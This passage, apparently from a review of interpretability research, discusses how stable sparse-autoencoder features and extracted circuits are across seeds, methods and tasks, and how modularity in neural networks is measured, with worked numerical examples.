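The real dictionaries for GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but a subspace fitted to the unstable features in one dictionary also fitted those in the others well. The researchers don't claim this explains every unstable feature. Still, comparing subspaces might show agreement between two circuits that comparing individual features would miss.

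Unstable features also have less effect. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. This is partly good news for concept circuits, but researchers who want to separate a concept from its keyword also need the features that respond to the keyword, which may be less reliable.

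As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Checking several seeds can therefore reveal that a dictionary is meaningless even when its interpretability score is high.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make dictionaries more stable. Archetypal SAEs, by Fel and colleagues, tie the features to reference points derived from the data. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes regularising the dictionary's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several dictionaries, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the features that recur most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary one, but this method requires training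 several dictionaries first.

Some design choices affect which directions a dictionary can learn. Costa and Tolooshams show that, under idealised conditions, an SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same weights pushes features that are active together towards perpendicular directions. Offsets and a separate encoder weaken this effect. Two related concepts could therefore overlap in one type of dictionary and not in another, even if dictionaries of the same type agree across many seeds.

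Two runs with the same seed and data should give the same dictionary, so agreement alone is easy to achieve. Paulo and Belrose say that Google DeepMind initialised every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

### Tests with known answers

If runs with different seeds all blend two concepts in the same way, their features will match but represent neither concept correctly. Researchers can detect this only in a model whose true units they know.

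In the sparse story model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, each active neuron in an MLP block adds a multiple of a known vector to the residual stream. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's block, which has 8,192 neurons with 8 active at a time. They gave the SAE and the transcoder the same number of features each, also with 8 active at a time. The SAE could in principle have reconstructed every output of the block perfectly by learning the neurons' vectors.

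The SAE didn't learn the neurons' vectors. The mean maximum cosine similarity between those vectors and the SAE's decoder vectors was 0.465, compared with 0.709 for the transcoder. Across other values of k and two other types of dictionary, each with three seeds, the SAE's score stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder always did better. But the SAE's reconstruction error was only 3.8% of the variance (1% for the transcoder), so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own units.

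Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder does better because it has to predict the block's output from its input, which leaves fewer convenient but wrong solutions. This favours transcoders for building circuits, but a score of 0.709 is far from complete recovery. A transcoder would score about the same if every learned vector blended two perpendicular neurons equally, though because the score is an average, it could also come from a mix of excellent and poor matches. The test also covers only one layer of a very small model, and its "true" units are neurons, which may not always correspond to concepts.

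### From unstable features to unstable circuits

None of these seed studies extracts the same concept's circuit from two dictionaries trained with different seeds, and it is unclear whether anyone has done this. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a benchmark under review that comes closer. It tests whether matched features have the same effect by ablating them and substituting one for the other.

Match rates between dictionaries give a rough estimate of how much a circuit could change with the seed. Suppose a concept's circuit has 10 features with each seed, 42% of them have a match in the other dictionary, and every match is also in the other circuit. The two circuits then share 4.2 features on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 4.2/15.8 = 0.27. The index would be 0.18 with the 30% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama, and 0.6 with the average of 75% that Gerasimov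 and colleagues found for GPT-2.

Circuits that researchers select by their effect on the output should do better than this, because stable features have most of the effect. Components based on coactivation, like those of Deng and colleagues, benefit less from this. Wilam's circuits avoid the problem by using MLP output dimensions, but those have the other problems described earlier.

Even without a dictionary, the circuit can change depending on how importance is measured. In the strings that Varadi and colleagues used, a pair of matching digits marks where a ring of atoms opens and closes. One attention head put 31% of its attention on the correct opening digit, which makes it look like the head that matches the pair. A head in the previous layer put only 3% there but had a much larger effect on the prediction than the first head did.

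Ablating the first head reduced the share of valid molecules to 80%, and ablating the second reduced it to 25%, compared with an average of 90% for random heads. Selecting a head by attention alone would have identified the first, which is less important. Attribution methods can disagree even when they all estimate effects on the output.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can be unstable and still be correct. Suppose two attention heads both carry the subject's number to the verb, and either one is enough. An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit may return one head on one run and the other on the next. Both circuits work, though they don't overlap at this step. Ablating either head alone does no harm, so both heads would fail a test of necessity.

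This kind of non-uniqueness could explain some of the instability Méloux and colleagues found when they slightly changed the examples or settings. The pronoun circuits in the replication of OpenAI's work are a different case, because circuits pruned with different seeds gave different outputs on new prompts and many didn't behave like the full model.

Ablating two circuits separately and then together can help distinguish these cases. If the circuits back each other up, removing both should do much more damage than the two separate ablations combined. If removing both also has no effect, the model probably relies on something else.

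### Comparing circuits across parts of a task

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) formally defines circuit stability: a model is stable if it uses much the same circuit for different parts of a task. This definition concerns consistency across inputs, not across extraction methods.

Sun doesn't decide which edges belong to the circuit. Each edge e gets a weight equal to its average effect on a performance score L:

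c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

This gives one list of weights for each subtask. The similarity of two subtasks is the Spearman rank correlation between their lists. The model is ε-circuit stable if the average similarity between subtasks is above a chosen number ε for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. All edges keep their weights, so the method has no threshold for including an edge.

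Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. Linking every pair of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups, including one of sums where the first number is longer and another of sums where the second is longer.

The model's accuracy at addition depended on the order of the numbers. When adding a two-digit number and a six-digit number, it was right 70% of the time if the six-digit number came first and 47% of the time if the two-digit number came first. The difference in circuits therefore accompanies a difference in behaviour. However, the number of groups depends on the cutoff for linking subtasks. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single group, so this method alone can't show whether the model has one circuit for addition or five.

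The rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to unimportant edges. The model has over 79,000 edges, but Sun used only the top 200 to form an ordinary circuit. If two subtasks had the same top 200 edges but the others were ranked randomly for each, their correlation would be below 0.01. Two subtasks can therefore share a circuit even when their correlation is low.

More stability in Sun's sense isn't always better. Microsoft's small language model Phi-1.5 used different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. If the only operator is "not", parentheses never change the answer, but adding them reduced accuracy by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a different circuit may be appropriate.

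In a third case, Sun divided sports questions into random groups, which comes closer to testing whether the extracted circuit depends on the sample of examples. Asking Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made their circuits more similar across these groups.

### Training the model again

Training with a new seed produces a different model, so comparing circuits across seeds shows whether a circuit is a typical solution to a task. It can't confirm that the extraction was right for any one model. Neuron 12 in one model has no special relation to neuron 12 in another, which makes individual neurons hard to compare, so researchers tend to compare larger parts.

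Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers with different seeds. Each model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The usual way to compute the digit is to divide N by B to the power D, round down, and take the remainder after division by B.

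The researchers searched each model for the attention routes it needs, where a route is one token position reading from another. The three circuits contained 18 different routes, 17 of which appeared in all three models. The models answered 93.4% of new questions correctly on average when each was limited to its own circuit's routes at the positions the search covered, compared with 99.8% for the full models.

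Repeating the search with nine combinations of thresholds for each model gave 27 results, 21 of which contained all 17 shared routes. These results are not independent, because looser thresholds mostly add routes, but the agreement across seeds doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice of thresholds.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable. Attention is the only way to move information between positions, so any model that solves the task must use it to bring N, B and D to the output. But instead of bringing them there separately, a model could have combined them at an earlier position and sent the result, as one would expect from the formula. The recurring separate routes are therefore informative about how these models solve the task.

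Linear probes alone would have suggested the wrong circuit. They could recover the result of the division almost perfectly at the position of D, so the model seemed to calculate it there and pass it on. To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the signal the output receives from that position with the corresponding one from another question. When the other question differed only in N or B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other question's answer 99.8% of the time. The output therefore used the value of D from that position, not the result of the division.

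The models also used the same route differently. When the researchers replaced the signal from the position of D in only one early layer, two of the models gave the other question's answer about 80% of the time, but the third did so only 43% of the time. All three had the route, but the third relied more on other layers to carry the same information. Comparing the models layer by layer would have shown less agreement than comparing their routes, 17 of which were shared.

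## Are circuits specific to one task or shared between tasks?

The three models that Darade and Thorat trained only convert numbers, so all of their circuitry belongs to one task. A language model does thousands of things with the same weights, so a set of units could recur on every addition problem just because the model needs those units for any text. Li and Subramani tested for this by extracting circuits for six tasks and removing each circuit while the model worked on the other tasks.

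### How the test works

Three of the tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and not false", and answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage. Two more, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are sets of multiple-choice science questions. The sixth is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a pen to" and should answer "Tom".

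The researchers used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others. They estimated each unit's effect with RelP and EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients that takes the slope at five points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They did this for coarse circuits, whose units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and for neuron circuits (about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons per model). The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the single-example circuits Cᵢ. Three scores describe it:

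reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without S) / original accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The random set comes from outside S and should have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Here is a made-up task with four examples:

| Example | Single-example circuit | Share that is in S |
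|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | 2/4 |
| 4 | A, C, H, I | 2/4 |

Only A, B and C appear in at least two examples, so S = {A, B, C} and reuse is 62.5%. Suppose the model's accuracy is 90%, and falls to 30% without S but only to 75% without three random units. Necessity is then (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. Suppose also that removing the other five tasks' circuits, one at a time, lowers accuracy on this task by 10, 30, 40, 50 and 70 points, an average of 40. Removing the task's own circuit lowers it by 60 points, so the specificity gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points.

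### Coarse circuits and neuron circuits

The real results were:

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Coarse circuits are therefore consistent but barely task-specific, while neuron circuits are task-specific but inconsistent. Replacing the units' activations with their averages instead of zero gave the same contrast, with slightly larger gaps.

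Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two circuits can share a block without sharing any of its neurons. This happens if, for example, two addition problems depend on different neurons in the same block.

The specificity gap doesn't correct for circuit size, which varies greatly between tasks. With EAP-IG, the neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B range from about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge to about 6,900 for the colour questions. Removing the colour circuit might do the most damage to its own task partly because the circuit is so large. ARC Challenge is therefore more convincing evidence of specificity. The model lost at least 55% of its accuracy on that task when the circuit's 170 or so neurons were removed. It lost no more than 31% when the other tasks' circuits were removed, though these have about 2,600 neurons on average. One of those circuits was for ARC Easy, a closely related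 task, so a comparison with only unrelated tasks might show a larger difference.

### Circuits that contain nearly every MLP block

The result for coarse circuits is less informative than it looks. The addition circuit that EAP-IG finds in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and some heads. A model without its MLP blocks will presumably fail at almost everything, so we would expect a gap close to zero even if some of the heads were specific to addition.

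The large circuits also make it hard to choose a matched control. With 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in the circuit, only two are left for the random set, so it can't have the same mix of components. Ablating it probably does less damage than ablating a properly matched set would, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

The coarse circuits that RelP finds in Gemma 2 2B include fewer MLP blocks, between 4 and 11 depending on the task. The model's specificity gap is 13.1 points with RelP and 0.4 with EAP-IG. In the Llama and Qwen models, RelP circuits generally include more MLP blocks, and the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Coarse circuits may therefore contain some task-specific parts that the indispensable MLP blocks conceal.

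Li and Subramani looked for such parts by splitting each pair of coarse circuits into the units both circuits share and the units found in only one. For this test, they used units that recur in every example. Removing the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the units found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task.

Addition was a clear exception. Removing its exclusive units eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Very small coarse circuits for addition, with 1% of the units, were also specific in most models. The expression task is the least informative because Gemma 2 2B answers it correctly only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so no ablation could show that a circuit is necessary for it.

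### Dictionary features behave like neurons

If a neuron contributes to many unrelated features, dictionary features might give circuits that are both specific and consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with published sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have about 16,000 features for each layer's residual stream. When they removed features, they kept the SAEs' error terms.

The specificity gap averaged 28.3% of each task's original accuracy for feature circuits, 29.7% for neuron circuits and −0.2% for coarse ones. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of this difference comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons.

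Features did give smaller circuits, averaging 226 units instead of 2,242. Larger dictionaries, with 65,000 features per layer, gave about the same reuse on two of the three tasks tested and slightly less on addition, so the small dictionary probably doesn't explain the result, but the error terms might. In one layer, the SAE failed to reconstruct 53% of the variance, and any information in that part survived the ablation.

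The IOI results show that a circuit can recur across examples without being necessary for the task. Removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Gemma 2 2B still answered every question correctly after the researchers removed the 256 features that recur in at least half of the IOI examples. But when they removed the 10% of features that mattered most for each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely.

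Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out "Tom" change with the names. This is plausible, but the second ablation removed many more features, between about 1,100 and 3,100 per example. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of features, chosen because they matter for a different IOI sentence.

### Two methods, one task

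The coarse circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23. For two different tasks, the average is 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits and about 0.38 between RelP circuits. The choice of method therefore affects a coarse circuit more than the choice of task does.

Much of this again comes from the MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of Gemma's 26 blocks must share at least 22 of them, so their index is at least 22/26 = 0.85, whatever the tasks are. RelP's addition circuit for the same model has 18 units, of which only 11 are MLP blocks. It can share at most those 11 with EAP-IG's 24, so the index between the two methods' circuits can't exceed 11/31 = 0.35.

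For neurons, the order is reversed. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except for the two ARC tasks, while the two methods' circuits for the same task have an average index of 0.16. Even these same-task circuits differ a lot in which neurons they include.

When two methods find different circuits for a task, the model could have several circuits for it, or one method may be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those that have little effect. In the four larger models tested, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. The overlap between the two methods' connections (Jaccard index) was 0.60 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.28 in the largest, with 1.4 billion. Low overlap isn't evidence of two mechanisms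 when only one of the circuits works.

### Shared parts as reusable operations

Finding the same units in several circuits needn't be a failure, because a model might use one part for every task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the best-known example, from GPT-2 Medium. It compares the circuit for IOI with one for questions about coloured objects, such as what colour the pencil is when the text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

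In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that a name occurs twice. "Inhibition heads" then stop later "mover heads" from attending to that name, so the mover heads copy the other name. In the colour circuit, similar heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. "Content gatherer heads" pass on which object the question is about, and the mover heads copy its colour. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of heads of the same size.

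Li and Subramani's result doesn't account for this overlap, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, not MLP blocks. But it raises the question of whether the shared heads are just as important for unrelated tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 14 MLP blocks and 3 heads that were common to all six task circuits. One of these heads attends mostly to a marker at the start of the text. The other two attend to relevant words in several tasks, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. GPT-2's mover heads could be general-purpose too.

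Merullo and colleagues also have evidence from an intervention, which doesn't depend on overlap. GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always names one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three. The researchers forced these heads, and another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

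The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so some improvement was expected. Changing only the head that directly lowers the probability of the wrong colours raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The second result is more interesting because the inhibition heads work mainly through the mover heads, which paid less attention to the wrong colours after the change, as expected from the IOI circuit. The inhibition and mover heads evidently can work together in the same way on both tasks, which is stronger evidence for a reusable operation than a high Jaccard index.

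*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied tasks that are more alike: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, four attention heads and several MLP blocks were important for all three. One head attends between members of a sequence only when they are in order. In a prompt that mixed months in order with numerals out of order, it connected the months but not the numerals. Another head attends to the last member and promotes the next one. These roles fit sequence continuation well, so the shared components are probably not all general-purpose.

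Their ablations in Llama-2-7B are harder to interpret. Removing the attention heads in any of the three circuits made the model fail on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when random heads were removed. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But Li and Subramani found that removing a coarse circuit often damages unrelated tasks as well. The tests on math-related prompts can't rule out that the same heads are also needed for something like a question about capital cities.

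### Combining circuits

If circuits are reusable operations, it should be possible to combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. The first word of each input specified the operation. They then extracted a circuit for each operation by training a mask over the output dimensions of the attention and MLP blocks.

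Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Some of this overlap could be due to chance, because the circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of the units, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24. Most circuits are smaller, so chance overlap is usually lower. The index was 0.36–0.42 between the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting, which all move symbols around. Li and Subramani likewise found that neuron circuits overlap mainly between closely related tasks.

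Testing one task's circuit on another task can give a misleading impression of reuse. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model's output on the swap task. But swapping changes only the two ends of a string, and on the symbols that differ, the copy circuit scored 0.01 because it was still copying.

Merging two circuits can produce a new ability. The "echo" operation copies a string and then repeats its last symbol, so A B C becomes A B C C. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it can do this, but a circuit with the units of both got 78% of the echo problems right. Merging the circuits for swapping and reversing produced a circuit that got 33% right on shifting, which moves the first symbol to the end.

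It isn't obvious that repeating and reversing a string would combine to produce echoing its last symbol. The full model can echo, and the merged circuit contains more of that model than either circuit alone, so some abilities may return no matter which units are added. Merging the repeat circuit with a random set of units as large as the reverse circuit would test this.

Merging also interfered with abilities the circuits had separately. The reverse circuit solved 96% of reversal problems and the swap circuit solved 27%, but the merged circuit solved only 45%. If the two circuits were independent modules, adding one shouldn't disrupt the other this much. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added units shift the activations towards those the model uses for another operation.

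### Does a task have one fixed circuit?

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits leave out about 96% of the neurons that matter most on a typical example, so a fixed list of neurons is a poor description of what the model does on that example. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit could instead be a "soft" set that varies with the input. For example, one could record that a neuron matters on 45% of addition problems, instead of excluding it because it falls short of 50%.

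Méloux and colleagues give another reason to avoid a sharp cutoff. The importance of a unit varies from input to input, even when researchers measure it exactly by patching one unit at a time. Averaging over a limited number of examples and then applying a cutoff can turn small differences into different circuits. They think weighting units by importance might reveal a stable core, surrounded by less important units that appear in some circuits but not others.

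Some of the variation between circuits depends on the prompt template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M and finds that different templates for the same task trigger different circuits. Averaging over templates can therefore produce a mixture of circuits that the model never uses on any single prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that IOI circuits from a multilingual model group first by template and then by language. A short list of circuits, with a rule for when the model uses each one, might describe such a task better than a single circuit.

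The choice of units matters here too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies a kind of attention head that it links to the model's representation of the task. On average, 73% of these heads are the same whether the prompt gives an instruction or a few examples, but different types of task tend to use different heads. So some heads appear to be consistent across prompt styles and specific to a type of task, which a coarse circuit full of MLP blocks could easily hide.

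Other studies find that circuits are partly shared. In *Weight Patching* (2026), the most important heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks overlap little, but ablating those for one task still partly affects the others. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches for different relations return different sets of heads, but each set contains a shared part that also works for other relations.

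A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later parts of the model differently. A list of units can't show either difference.

All of this makes it risky to define a concept circuit as whatever stays the same across examples. Wilam's strictest setting keeps only dimensions that are active on at least 80% of the variations for every pairing of a concept. When Li and Subramani required neurons to be important on 85% of a task's examples, almost none qualified, even on tasks that the models solve nearly perfectly. Wilam selected units by activity rather than importance, which may be why those circuits weren't empty. The important units may still change from one example to the next.

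## Does a stable circuit show that the network is modular?

Stable circuits would not show that a network is modular, even if every concept had one. A circuit is stable if it stays the same whatever thresholds, dictionaries or random seeds researchers use. A stability test only compares versions of the same circuit, whereas modularity depends on how the circuit relates to the rest of the network.

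For example, suppose the circuits for loops and for conditionals have 50 units each, and every extraction method returns each circuit's same 50 units. Both circuits are then perfectly stable. If they have 45 units in common, they contain 50 + 50 − 45 = 55 different units between them, and their Jaccard index is 45/55 = 0.82. Ablating the loop circuit would also remove 90% of the conditional circuit, so the two are not separate modules.

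### The missing premises

Stable circuits don't show that a network is modular unless different circuits also share few units. Li and Subramani found that the overlap depends on the choice of units. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped heavily, but most neuron circuits had almost no overlap.

Little overlap between circuits isn't enough to make a network modular if the circuits are densely connected to each other. Even in the very small circuit that closes a Python string, the four main components have 41 edges, and 32 of them lead outside the circuit.

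Finally, in a modular network, ablating one circuit should damage its own concept and spare the others. A stable circuit may fail this test because its units have no effect on the output or because other units compensate for them. When Wilam ablated concept-only sets in Qwen, the effects were small.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* makes a similar distinction. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system as somewhat specialised if a function consistently uses only one part of it, and as modular only if this specialisation is very pronounced. (In another sense, every transformer is modular because engineers build it from repeated blocks. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, treats this as a separate meaning of the word.)

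Unstable circuits don't show that a network lacks modules either, because the network could have clean modules that a noisy extraction method doesn't find reliably.

### Calculating graph modularity

The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected if each unit kept its number of connections but they were otherwise random. For a network with m connections,

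Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum is over the groups, where e is the number of connections inside a group and d is the total number of connections its units have, counting internal connections twice.

In a network of six units, two groups of three are each fully connected, and one more connection joins the groups. The network has m = 7 connections, with e = 3 inside each group, and the degrees of the units in each group sum to d = 7. Its modularity is Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. If the same units are rewired so that each group has one internal connection and five connections run between the groups, m and d stay the same, but e falls to 1 and Q falls to 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) = −0.21.

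The lists of units are identical in both networks, so a list can't determine the modularity, Q. Wilam's circuits have this problem because they are sets of active dimensions without edges. The standard formula for Q also puts every unit in exactly one group, so it can't treat two circuits that share 45 units as two groups.

Researchers can instead create edges from activations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates 4,096 units across 1,000 samples, keeps the 20 strongest correlations for each unit, and looks for communities. But units can be active together without being connected, for example because they receive the same input. Q therefore measures whether units respond in groups, not whether they are wired in groups. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calculates Q from the similarity between units and warns that modularity in graph theory differs from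 modularity in engineering.

### Clusters in the weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* avoids this problem by using the weights as edges. Each neuron in an image classifier is a node, and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. An algorithm divides the neurons into a chosen number of clusters, usually 12. A score called the n-cut then adds up the share of each cluster's edge strength that leads to other clusters, so a lower n-cut means the clusters are more separate.

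A few large weights can create clusters by accident, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. In one test, they trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights and looked for ten clusters. All ten networks had cleaner clusters than any of their 320 shuffled versions.

However, the difference was small, and the clusters, though clearly not accidental, were far from isolated. On average, about 71% of a cluster's edge strength led to other clusters, compared with 74% in the shuffled networks. The share fell to 67% when training also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons.

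The researchers expected cleaner clusters when a task has two independent parts. They put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. As a control, they trained other networks to name the digit shown in a matching pair. The networks that added had cleaner clusters relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts weren't lower. Larger networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection also had cleaner clusters than their shuffled versions, while a mid-sized network trained on smaller images usually didn't.

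Clusters in the weights may not have separate functions. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by removing the part of a cluster in one layer and comparing the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important, but the average cluster wasn't always more important than a random group. Neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same visual features, but not to the same image classes, the categories that the networks had learned to name.

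### Learned weight masks

Csordás and colleagues start from a function instead and look for the weights it needs. They freeze a trained network and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The training rewards good performance on one task and penalises the number of weights kept. Unlike a mask over units, a mask over weights can show that two tasks use the same neurons but different connections between them.

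In the example with 45 shared units, the network may separate loops and conditionals more than the Jaccard index suggests if the two computations use different weights between those units. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, which can carry signals for several computations.

Networks that either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, showed some specialisation. Both operations used the same input and output units, but their weight masks shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. In a test with two separate additions, the network had learned the same operation twice. Separate weights for each task can therefore mean that the network has failed to reuse a module.

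Csordás and colleagues found something similar in a transformer that translates commands, such as "jump twice", into a series of actions. They first trained it on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a restricted set, for example one with "jump" alone but no combinations of "jump" with other words. The restricted set still contained all the rules, but the masked network did much worse on the missing combinations. They conclude that the transformer uses some weights only for particular combinations instead of applying a general rule.

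They also trained masks for image classifiers on data with one class missing. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only a little on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

A modular network should show selective damage like this, but the method may partly cause it. When the training data contains no aeroplanes, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing weights that favour it can improve the mask's score. Csordás and colleagues limited this effect by using the output-layer mask from the full dataset, but the mask could still suppress the class in earlier layers. The transformer test has the same weakness, because keeping weights that only the missing combinations need does not improve the mask's score.

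### Communities of attention heads

In 2026, a study measured both structure and function in ordinary language models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, works out from the weights alone which parts of a model could pass information to each other. Let W be the matrix with which one part writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix with which a later part reads from it. The strength of the connection is

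C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high if the directions in which the first part writes most strongly are the ones the second part reads most strongly. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine between a write direction and a read direction.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang tested 28,512 possible connections between them and kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and the number of layers between the heads. A community-detection algorithm, which searches for groups with a high modularity score (Q), then divided the heads into five groups. These algorithms usually find groups with a positive Q even in a random network, so the division alone is weak evidence of modules. The groups changed little across ten runs with different random seeds.

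One group of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's known induction heads. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated passage by finding the current token earlier in the text and copying the token that came next. To test the group, Wang gave GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original.

Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Replacing the outputs of just the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the other 25 heads seem to matter too. Wang found similar results in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

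This is much stronger evidence for a module than a stable list of active units, because Wang identified the group by its connections and then showed that a function depends on it. But Wang ablated only this group, and chose it because its function was already known. A double dissociation would require a different group that matters for another ability but not for induction. In-context copying is a general ability that could help with many tasks, so even a module for it wouldn't be a circuit for a concept like iteration.

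### Training for modularity

If ordinary training produces only weak modules, researchers can train for stronger ones. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* adds a penalty that makes the network easier to divide into clusters. In small digit classifiers with most weights removed, the penalty reduced the share of edge strength between clusters from 59% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

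When no weights were removed, the penalty reduced the share from 84% to 74% without lowering accuracy. But shuffled versions of these networks averaged only 68%. The penalty apparently changed the sizes of the weights so that any arrangement was easier to cluster, rather than arranging them into especially good clusters.

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes a training method inspired by the brain, where long connections use more resources. The method gives every neuron a position in space, penalises each connection in proportion to its length, and swaps neurons during training to shorten the connections further. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

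These methods change the wiring to try to produce separate functions. Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest that this requires extremely sparse connections between modules, and the researchers think that encouraging functional separation by other means might work better. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs, so that only a few groups process each one. The resulting networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, and the activity of their groups correlates with image classes. The correlation shows which group responds to a class, but not whether the network would fail on that class without that group.

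OpenAI's weight-sparse training doesn't directly reward modules either. It limits the number of connections but not where they go, so a network could meet the limit with all its connections running between groups.

### Invariant subspaces

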